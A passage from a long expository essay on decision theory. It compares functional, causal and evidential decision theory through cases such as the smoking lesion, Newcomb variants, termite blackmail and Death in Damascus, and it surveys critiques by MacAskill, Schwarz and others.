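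The smoking lesion has almost the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes can be renamed "smoking" and an empty box "cancer" without changing the probabilities or payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares still consider the problems different, and show why by offering a CDT agent two contracts. She signs a contract to take one box, which takes effect before the forecast, because it makes the predictor likely to fill the box. She rejects a contract not to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer has spread, because it can't improve her health.

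### An agent who notices her urge

Defenders of EDT reply that the agent can learn something from her own urge to smoke. If she feels it, and only people with the lesion do, she belongs in the top row of the table, where smokers and abstainers are equally likely to get cancer. Smoking then gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer. It is worth −$249,000 and abstaining −$250,000, so EDT recommends smoking.

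This is the tickle defence, in which the "tickle" is a feeling that reveals the agent's condition before she acts. Since an agent may feel nothing in particular, the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a more general version, which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains. Eells assumes that a common cause can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking seem best. Once she knows her own beliefs and desires, her act tells her nothing more about the cause. Writing T for this self-knowledge:

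P(cancer | smoke, T) = P(cancer | abstain, T)

By the same argument, an EDT agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the forecast were based only on those beliefs and desires. Arif Ahmed, another defender of EDT, uses the tickle defence in cases like the smoking lesion but still supports taking one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence works against the smoking lesion. EDT recommends abstaining only if the agent doesn't know her own desires, lives among people who don't follow EDT, and doesn't know that other people decide differently from her. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. *Smoking Lesion* also describes the problem's details as needlessly confusing and suggests a similar problem about toxoplasmosis, an infection.

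Skyrms found a difficulty with the tickle defence. Huttegger presents it for Newcomb's problem, but it applies here too. Suppose the agent learns about her own mind by deliberating, so that the surer she is of what she will do, the less evidence her act gives her about the lesion. While she is undecided, smoking is still evidence that she has the lesion, so she leans towards abstaining. She stops leaning further once her probability of cancer given smoking is only 0.1 percentage points higher than given abstaining, because the pleasure of smoking then offsets the difference.

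For example, if the difference is 18 points when her probability of smoking, x, is 50% and shrinks in proportion to x(1 − x), she gets stuck when x is about 0.14%, so she almost certainly abstains even though she knows her own mind nearly perfectly. Huttegger shows that other plausible models of deliberation avoid this result. He concludes that EDT and CDT then conflict only if the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

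### Paying to weaken bad news

The tickle defence doesn't protect EDT in every case. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true may send her a letter asking for $1,000. He always tells the truth, and he sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

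- She has no termites, and she will pay if she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she won't pay if she gets the letter.

The letter explains this rule. If she receives it, paying is evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying, even if she knows exactly what she wants and what she is going to do.

Her answer doesn't affect whether she has termites, so CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. Under FDT, her decision function does affect whether she gets the letter, so refusing saves her money. If 1% of houses have termites, people who would pay lose an average of $10,000 to termites and $990 to the predictor, while people who would refuse lose only the $10,000.

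In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) argue that EDT's real mistake is to recommend giving something up just to get better news. The title refers to the philosopher David Lewis's complaint that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". They don't think Newcomb's problem proves him right, because FDT also recommends taking only one box, and it gives no weight to news for its own sake. Their own example involves no predictor.

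Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. Before he finds out the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes. After tails, the light is red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time, and after heads it is the other way round. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red, and he has just seen red.

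If John doesn't pay, the red light makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may be in the second round and seeing red only because he paid in the first, so the light is weaker evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his probability of torture is then about 86.7%. EDT therefore recommends paying if John would give up even $100 to avoid torture. In this version of the case, the two lights differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are identical.

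But paying has no effect on the coin, and people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. They only see more red lights, each of which is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts migraines to add some false warnings so that each warning is less worrying. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT, because the evidence comes from John's choice itself, not from a desire he could notice beforehand.

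Isaacs and Levinstein admit that EDT would probably give a different answer if it also required an act to remain the best choice once the agent expected to do it. They reject this requirement because it sometimes rules out every option. Their objection therefore applies to classic EDT.

John's payment differs from the sacrifices that FDT recommends. Sleepers who would cut off a leg wake up more often than those who wouldn't, but people who would pay the kidnappers escape torture no more often than anyone else.

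### Reading a gene

Under FDT, a correlation justifies a loss only if its source depends on the output of the agent's decision function. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem tests only for a gene that is common among two-boxers, and her forecasts are right 99.9% of the time. EDT recommends taking one box, but FDT recommends taking both, because the gene would be the same if the decision function returned something else. FDT does recommend taking one box if the predictor instead uses a crude model of the agent's reasoning, even if she is right only 51% of the time.

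This distinction also determines when FDT recommends the harsher sacrifices. If the predictor had woken everyone with a gene that is common among people who cut off their legs, FDT would recommend that the sleeper keep his legs. If she had put the bomb in Left after reading a gene, FDT would recommend taking Right.

If FDT agents take both boxes whatever genes they have, the gene doesn't predict what they do, even if the test is right 99.9% of the time for the general population. An FDT agent with the gene common among one-boxers gets $1,001,000. The smoking statistics can mislead someone who follows EDT in the same way. If the gene affected FDT agents' choices by changing their desires, they might notice those desires, and the tickle defence would apply to them too.

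In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that most predictors would be more like the gene reader than like someone running a simulation. A predictor might look at the agent's past choices, or paint the $1,000 box the agent's favourite colour so that he would find it hard to leave the box behind. In such cases, FDT would recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested to him that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replies that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

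That is a good objection to anyone who supports one-boxing only because one-boxers are usually richer. Yudkowsky and Soares have the further reason that the forecast depends on the decision. They can accept that FDT recommends one-boxing less often than readers expected. FDT would then also recommend fewer sacrifices.

### When a process becomes a predictor

MacAskill also doubts that there is a clear line between a gene and a predictor. In one case, a physical process makes people likely to take one box and also puts the million in the box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. In a second case, someone observes the process, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the million there herself. FDT presumably recommends taking one box in this case, although the process affects the same things as before.

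The observer might understand only part of what she is doing, or nothing at all. One could also complicate the original process in small steps until it resembled a person making a forecast. MacAskill argues that FDT's recommendation would have to change suddenly somewhere in this series. He finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could determine how many boxes one should take.

A sudden change in the recommended act isn't a problem in itself. EDT's recommendation switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but at that point the options are almost equally good. In MacAskill's series, the accuracy can stay at 99% throughout, yet under FDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less than two-boxing just before the switch and $979,000 more just after it.

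An agent could avoid this jump by being uncertain whether the process depends on its decision function. If it gives this a probability of q, taking one box is better when:

979,000q > 1,000(1 − q), which means q > about 0.1%.

The value of one-boxing then rises gradually with q. But this assumes there is a fact about whether the process depends on the function, which MacAskill also disputes.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

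MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that always shows the opposite sign. For 6288 + 1048, the first shows 7336 and the second −7336. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the sum, so it runs a different algorithm. But if people there use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no further fact could settle which is true.

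A predictor's model of an agent raises the same problem. Whether FDT recommends taking one box or both depends on whether the model's symbols are read in a way that makes it run the agent's algorithm. Looser standards of interpretation also count too many things as running that algorithm. With a complicated enough interpretation, part of the US economy might count as running the agent's decision function, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changed whenever its decision did.

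A comment on Bentham's Bulldog's post gives a partial answer to the problem of notation. In its example, twins play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout a full record of one twin's reasoning produces a valid record of the other's, so the twins must make the same choice even though their inputs differ. A similar proof covers programs that are exact translations of each other.

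These proofs work without a general definition of "the same algorithm", but they don't help with a twin who is merely similar or a predictor who uses shortcuts.

### Supposing something impossible

Even when two systems clearly run the same function, FDT requires the agent to suppose that this function returns an output that it doesn't actually return. MacAskill considers a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so such a world might have no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. An FDT agent that imagined its own algorithm giving a different output would have to imagine a similar world, and would learn nothing from this about whether a box contained money.

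Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. Agents also need to answer only a narrow question about how a forecast would change. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares says that he and his colleagues can do this in many simple cases but don't know how to do it in general. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work on FDT.)

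The comparison with a conjecture works best while the agent doesn't yet know what FDT recommends. Once the agent has worked that out, the other output is more like a sum it knows to be wrong, but FDT still requires the agent to consider that output.

Schwarz also asks how much else the agent must imagine changing. If it imagines that FDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it may also have to imagine FDT recommending that Twinky confess. It might then choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. The agent can't avoid this by imagining that it uses another decision function because, as Yudkowsky and Soares found, it would still have to imagine predictors forecasting as if its actual function behaved differently.

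### Whether FDT recommends anything

MacAskill concludes that FDT is less a theory than a "promissory note". Bentham's Bulldog goes further, arguing that unless the predictor exactly simulates the agent, there is no fact about what the predictor's algorithm would return if the agent's algorithm returned something different.

He considers replacing the impossible supposition with ordinary evidence. The agent would ask how much money it would expect to have if it learned that its algorithm returned "one box". But learning that its algorithm returned "smoke" would also make it expect cancer. An agent following the new theory would therefore abstain from harmless smoking and take one box when the predictor reads a gene, which FDT is meant to avoid.

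One could instead count only evidence about other algorithms. Bentham's Bulldog then imagines an algorithm that checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her smoking is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so on this view she should again abstain, even though her decision has no more effect on that algorithm than it had on the lesion.

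These arguments show that FDT can't replace its central supposition with a correlation, even one between algorithms, but they don't show that it never recommends anything. Exact copies with the same input must give the same output, so the only real choice is whether both give one answer or both give the other. The problem arises with imperfect copies, which include nearly all realistic predictors. Critics who say that FDT has no content can claim only that, on its defenders' reading, it tells the agent to burn in Bomb.

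### Looking for a usable match

In 2026, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT proposed a version called pragmatic FDT, which tries to avoid these problems by giving up on a general definition of sameness. Its agent follows four steps:

1. It works out what CDT recommends and how much that is worth.
2. It looks for processes in the world that probably match its own decision-making.
3. For each match, it finds the best way to respond to its possible inputs, supposing that the matching process responds accordingly. It weights the result by the probability that the match is real and uses CDT's calculation for the remaining probability.
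4. It adopts the best result if that beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follows CDT.

Two processes match when the inputs and outputs of one can be translated into those of the other. If f is the agent's function, g the other process, and φ the translation, they match when g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)) for every relevant input x. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the input sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the answer, so it doesn't matter what the foreign minus sign "really" means. The agent can also ignore the US economy unless it finds a usable match there.

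Under pragmatic FDT, an agent smokes, takes one box when the predictor simulates it, and takes both boxes when the predictor reads a gene. Bentham's Bulldog's lesion-checking algorithm doesn't change this, because its output depends on the lesion and not on the agent's decision. In MacAskill's series, the recommendation changes when a usable match appears, and it can change back. An agent that could tell whether it was inside the simulation would do best to take one box there and both boxes in reality.

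However, the translation alone can't exclude the gene. In a single choice, the agent's function and the gene test each return one answer, and the two answers can always be paired. To find a real match, the agent has to know whether the other process would have changed if the agent had decided differently. Pragmatic FDT relies on testing for this, including randomised trials. For example, before the forecasts are made, an experimenter could persuade a randomly chosen half of a group to take one box. A predictor who models their reasoning would change her forecasts for that half, but one who reads their genes would not.

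This test makes FDT's distinction easier to apply, and it agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's two contracts, since signing a contract would influence the first predictor but not the second. It works less well in Procreation. No experiment on the son could change what his father decided, so under a strict version of the test the son would find no usable match and would remain childless. If he may instead infer a match from the theory he shares with his father, he has children, as before.

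Weighting by probability also doesn't explain how to treat imperfect copies. Being 80% sure that a twin is an exact copy is different from knowing that she is a rough copy who agrees 80% of the time. The agent still needs to know which of the twin's decisions would change along with its own.

The weights make some sacrifices harder to justify. The sleeper, for example, might value his life awake at $1,000,000 and his leg at $300,000. If the predictor's model matches his decision-making, a policy of cutting is better by $698,300. If it doesn't, he is awake anyway and cutting costs him $300,000. He should cut only if he is more than about 30% sure that the model matches.

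This calculation still counts the possibility that he never woke. The four steps don't specify whether he may use his knowledge that he is awake. If he may, pragmatic FDT would tell him to keep his leg even with a perfect match.

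## Whether agents who accept the loss do better

Even if someone could say exactly which predictions depend on an agent's decision, the agent would still need a reason to accept losing a leg or a reputation because of that dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons, but they think the others depend on the fact that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. They argue that even supporters of CDT and EDT should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children for the children's own good.

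Causal decision theorists have heard versions of this argument for decades. Schwarz summarizes the usual version, known as "Why ain'cha rich?", as the claim that one-boxing foreseeably returns more than two-boxing. *Newcomb University* lists David Lewis and James Joyce among the philosophers who have discussed it.

### What counts as doing better

Schwarz says it isn't clear whether FDT agents do better, because that depends on how one measures success. One can compare agents who already face a choice, everyone who might face it, or whole lifetimes.

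In a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, FDT agents lose less than CDT agents on average but far more once they have been blackmailed. A blackmailer has written a program that would publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 can stop it, so she starts it and sends a demand letter only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Of 10,000 FDT agents, nine receive the letter, refuse to pay, and lose $9,000,000 between them. All 10,000 CDT agents receive it and pay, losing $10,000,000 between them. The average loss is $900 under FDT and $1,000 under CDT. Among agents who have received the letter, however, each FDT agent loses $1,000,000 and each CDT agent loses $1,000.

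An FDT agent would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays. This looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.)

In 2019, a commenter on Schwarz's post argued that situations where CDT agents do better are either impossible or less likely than those where FDT agents do better. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks it is more appropriate to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He says selfish CDT agents generally do better by that measure, although he admits he can't prove that it is the right measure.

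Each measure favors a different theory. When an agent knows its situation, CDT recommends the act with the highest utility there, so no theory can do better among agents in the same situation. UDT recommends the policy with the highest average utility over the situations that might arise, so no theory can do better across everyone who might face them, provided the agent's prior beliefs are accurate.

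If we compare agents over their lifetimes, which may seem fairer, the result depends on which problems they meet. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. It uses the same boxes as the opaque Newcomb problem, but a demon has put a million dollars in box B only if she found that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people who would take one box in the original problem usually get only $1,000. Schwarz's earlier post mentions an "even more obvious case" of CDT agents doing better, which is apparently this one.

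The following table is for the transparent Newcomb problem. The demon predicts what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, and all forecasts are 99% accurate.

| Who or what is compared | FDT | CDT | Does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who see the million | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | CDT |
| Everyone who enters the game | $990,010 | $11,000 | FDT |
| A lifetime with one game and one Revenge | $1,001,010 | $1,002,000 | CDT |
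| A lifetime with two games and one Revenge | $1,991,020 | $1,013,000 | FDT |

A commenter on Schwarz's later post thinks real life is more like the last row, because vengeful demons are rare but people constantly decide whether to trust someone based on what they think of his character, which resembles Newcomb's problem. Schwarz wonders whether this assumes too simple a view of what people want, since fewer everyday situations are Newcomb problems if people also care about their integrity, their reputation and each other.

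The table also assumes that the FDT agent doesn't know about the demon. A UDT agent that expected to face one game and one Revenge would take both boxes in the game, because a policy of taking one would cost it $990 over the two problems. An FDT agent would do the same if its model included the demon. Newcomb's Revenge therefore harms agents who are wrong about which predictors they will face. It shows that nobody can say which policy pays best without knowing which predictors exist, but it doesn't show that planning a policy is a mistake.

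### Which dilemmas are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory does best in every possible dilemma. Someone could reward only those who follow EDT, or only those who follow an "alphabetical decision theory" that always picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. They also mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is essentially Newcomb's Revenge. They set such cases aside as unfair.

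They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They think FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all such problems, and say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair one where it does worse. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why an agent takes one box, so a CDT agent could also get the million by taking one box.

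Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this definition of fairness is incomplete. Suppose someone has a copy of the FDT agent Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, but a CDT agent may not. The outcome depends only on what each player does, yet the game seems unfair to Fiona. They would rather compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know how to make such substitutions in general.

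Schwarz objects to the word "depends". If it means that the act is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, a causalist can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many, but not all, fair problems. But he considers it peculiar and "tailored to FDT", and knows of no independent standard by which FDT always wins.

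He also thinks Newcomb's problem is no fairer than Newcomb's Revenge, because each demon gives a million to the people she believes have a certain disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the demon in Newcomb's problem responds to what the agent does in that problem, while the demon in Newcomb's Revenge responds to what the agent would do in a different one. This reply works fairly well when the boxes are opaque. It is less convincing when they are transparent, since most two-boxers then find box B empty because of what they would have done if it had been full. If facing an empty box and facing a full one are different dilemmas, the demon in the transparent problem also punishes agents for what they would do in another dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares have to count them as one dilemma, which is natural only for someone who judges policies rather than acts.

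### What Fred would have to give back

The case of Fred and Alice tests this definition. Alice paid Fred $20 instead of $10 for walking her dog because FDT would recommend returning $9. He therefore ends up with $11 if he follows FDT and $20 if he follows CDT.

The commenter who first suggested the case chose small sums on purpose. He thought Newcomb's problem makes one-boxing sound right because it resembles a story about greed, in which a person loses a large gift by reaching for a little more. Fred, by contrast, has earned his money, and $9 is a small sum. The commenter also argued that Alice is fair by any normal definition, because what she does doesn't depend on which theory Fred follows.

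The case is awkward for FDT because Alice asks what FDT recommends, regardless of which theory Fred follows. She therefore pays him $20 whether he follows FDT or CDT. The CDT agent ends up $9 better off than the FDT agent, both among people Alice has already paid and among everyone she might hire. In Blackmail, FDT at least does better in the wider comparison.

A defender can answer as Heighn does about Procreation, which has the same structure. In a passage that omnizoid quotes, Heighn says that Procreation punishes FDT agents for following FDT "in the first place", not for what they decide. A proper comparison must give both agents the same problem, as Procreation* was meant to do. With the same change, Alice would predict what Fred himself will do. An FDT Fred would then get $20 and return $9, leaving him with $1 more than the $10 a CDT Fred would get.

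But "the same problem" can mean two things here. CDT wins by $9 if both Freds deal with the same Alice, who studies FDT, while FDT wins by $1 if each deals with an Alice who studies him. To argue that the CDT agent had an easier problem in the first case, Heighn needs a reason to prefer the second reading that doesn't already assume FDT. Causalists have the same difficulty in reverse when they complain that one-boxers face an easier version of Newcomb's problem because their boxes contain more money.

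### Average wealth and average health

Bentham's Bulldog gives several objections to the claim that FDT brings the most utility. One is that FDT is unfinished and recommends nothing, so it can't bring anyone utility. Another is that adopting FDT plainly doesn't always benefit the agent. He says that if he adopted it in the actual world, academic philosophers would think him silly, which would make him sad, and he would miss the fun of arguing with its supporters.

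Defenders of FDT would call these effects unfair or irrelevant, and say that they count only the utility that results from the output of an agent's decision algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog replies that everyone can make a similar claim, since CDT brings the most utility causally and EDT brings the most evidentially. The theories disagree about which kind of utility matters, so none of them can win by doing best on its own measure.

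He also argues that EDT agents do best in the smoking lesion case. They are less likely to smoke, and people who don't smoke are healthier on average, though not because they abstain. Defenders of FDT can't say that averages aren't what matters here and still use averages against CDT.

This depends on how people come to follow EDT. In the earlier figures, 11% of the whole population gets cancer. If an experimenter assigned the theories at random, the EDT agents would all abstain, but 11% of them would still get cancer, for an average loss of $110,000. The FDT and CDT agents would all smoke and would get cancer just as often as the EDT agents, but their enjoyment of smoking would reduce their average loss to $109,000. EDT agents are healthier only if people with the lesion are less likely to follow EDT, or less likely to do what it recommends.

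Bentham's Bulldog is still right that raw averages can't decide between the theories. The comparison that favours FDT over EDT here assigns theories to agents at random, so it measures what adopting a theory causes. In other cases, the result depends on when the experimenter assigns the theories. In the transparent Newcomb problem, FDT agents end up richer if she assigns them before the forecast, but CDT agents do if she waits until the predictor has filled the boxes. Choosing when to assign the theories therefore raises the original question of whether to judge an agent by what it can still affect.

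### Good dispositions and rational acts

Like Parfit, causalists can distinguish a disposition worth having from a rational act. They can accept that agents who are willing to pay do better in the desert and still hold that paying is irrational. Bentham's Bulldog holds that decision theory concerns only the act, though one reader of his post complained that he was winning the argument by definition.

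Heighn denies that a disposition can be good to have but irrational to act on. He argues that the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that produces that act, so if it is best to be an agent who pays, it is best to pay. omnizoid replies that Heighn assumes what he needs to prove, and gives the example of a demon who tortures only very rational people. People would then be better off being irrational, but this wouldn't change what rationality is.

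Heighn's argument shows that nobody can be a reliable payer and also regularly refuse, but not that paying is as valuable as being a payer. The traveller's disposition to pay gets him out of the desert, and his payment costs him $1,000. He can't have one without the other, but he can still ask which of them benefited him. omnizoid's demon punishes people for being rational, however they behave. Yudkowsky and Soares already call that unfair, so this example doesn't settle what to say about a driver who cares only whether the traveller pays.

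In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), published three decades before FDT, David Gauthier described "constrained maximisers", who keep agreements with people they expect to do the same, even when they could gain by cheating. Because others can partly detect this disposition, constrained maximisers can make profitable agreements that cheats miss. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt such a disposition, it is rational to act on it, but Parfit rejected this inference.

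By 1994, Gauthier had limited his view, holding that one should carry out a plan only if doing so still leaves one better off than if one had never adopted it. The traveller passes this test, since paying and living is better than dying in the desert. Donald fails it when Stormy threatens him, since refusing ruins him and he would have lost only $1 if he had never planned to refuse. The agent in Bomb also fails it. Gauthier's later view therefore supports accepting a loss in return for a benefit one has received, but not when a policy has turned out badly, whereas FDT recommends accepting the loss in both cases.

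Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's manuscript discussed neither Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* nor Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", although both resemble FDT. The 2017 paper does list a later article by Gauthier among works with similar ideas. In his later post, Schwarz describes a family of theories, including Fisher's and FDT, on which agents should choose acts according to whether agents who do well are disposed to choose them. But these theories can recommend different acts. If Fred considers which people in his position do well, he can keep the $20, because those who keep it do well. FDT tells him to return $9 because it has him suppose that FDT itself made a different recommendation, and Alice consulted FDT.

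FDT's argument from success therefore needs two premises. The first is that its measure of success is one that someone who doesn't yet accept FDT has reason to adopt. The second is that a disposition's success counts in favor of each act it produces, including the act of a person who knows she is the exception. The best support FDT's defenders have for the second premise is that a theory of choice should recommend its own use. A causalist can answer that a theory may describe rational acts correctly and still recommend becoming irrational when someone rewards irrationality.

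Causalists, too, need an independent reason for their view that an act should be judged only by what it can still cause. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it begs the question to say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, since the dispute is about whether one-boxing is irrational. The usual reason is that the agent can't change anything else. Everyone accepts that, but FDT's defenders deny that choosing well is only a matter of changing things, so causalists have to argue that it is.

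### Selling boxes to a causalist

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue that CDT agents can lose money even when no predictor has rewarded their rivals in advance, which would weaken the causalists' position. They describe one choice in which a CDT agent loses money in expectation, and a sequence of choices that guarantees a loss.

In the sequence Schwarz sets out in *More troublesome sequential choices*, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. A reliable predictor has put $3 in each box she expected the agent not to buy. She can't have expected it to buy both, so at least one box holds $3, and before deciding, the agent must consider at least one of the boxes at least 50% likely to hold the money. A CDT agent buys that box because its expected value is at least $1.50. But if the predictor foresees 90%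 of purchases, the box the agent buys holds $3 only 10% of the time. The agent then pays $1 for an average of 30 cents and loses 70 cents on average. The seller profits on average whenever the predictor foresees more than two thirds of purchases.

Now suppose the agent can pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid the offer. If it expects to buy a box and lose 70 cents, it pays. It then loses 20 cents for certain, although it could have kept its money by buying neither box. EDT and FDT agents buy neither, because they expect each box to be nearly worthless if they buy it.

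Schwarz replies that this argument uses a version of CDT that relies on the agent's beliefs before deliberating. He prefers a version on which an act must still look best when the agent chooses it. An agent that has settled on buying a box should expect that box to be empty, so it can't rationally buy it. Nor can it rationally settle on buying neither, because it should then expect each to contain $3. Schwarz concludes that it should stay undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent.

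If she can foresee this, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz still finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who said that rationality gives no guidance here. An agent that expected to buy a box anyway should pay the 20 cents. This seems a fair account of an agent protecting itself from its own mistakes, but it leaves CDT without a clear recommendation in a problem where EDT and FDT have an obvious one.

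Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* gives an example that Schwarz finds more puzzling. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. Whether the agent expects to keep its box or exchange it, the next box looks $100 better, so a CDT agent pays the $60. The predictor foresaw this, so the agent usually ends up with an empty box and loses $60. An EDT agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

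Gallow, who defends CDT, urges caution about treating such losses as proof of irrationality. He compares the agent's earlier and later selves to people who each act sensibly but together ruin a common pasture. Schwarz doubts the comparison, because both selves care about the same total. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, since the predictor leaves a debt in the CDT agent's first box and none in the EDT agent's. *Frustration and Delay* describes another choice, in which a CDT agent turns down a free $1,000 and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer for it.

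Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a similar complaint with a man who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has perfectly predicted where he will be. The man values his life at $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent wants to flee if it expects to stay, and wants to stay if it expects to flee. Someone then offers to sell the man a truly random coin for $1, which would give him a 50% chance of avoiding Death. A CDT agent declines because it treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it calculates as if it already had at least a 50% chance of survival.

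If these arguments succeed, they count against at least some versions of CDT, but they provide much less support for self-sacrifice. The agent who sensibly refuses to buy a box hasn't looked inside it, and EDT also recommends refusing, without ever recommending that anyone take a bomb they can see. Someone could reject CDT because of the seller's boxes and still pay Stormy her dollar.

### Decisions and policies

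The decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT thinks that FDT's critics are judging single decisions while its defenders are judging whole policies. He sees no contradiction in calling it rational to have a policy of never paying ransoms and also rational to pay one after receiving a demand, provided that paying doesn't encourage more demands. On this view, CDT describes rational decisions and FDT describes rational policies, but the meaning of "rational" doesn't determine which of them people ought to care about.

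He compares the dispute to an old one in game theory about whether to honour a commitment once doing so is no longer beneficial. That comparison explains why further examples of FDT agents getting rich or burning have changed so few minds. But it doesn't settle what Donald should do when Stormy makes her demand. He has to either pay or refuse, even if one is the better decision and the other is the better policy.
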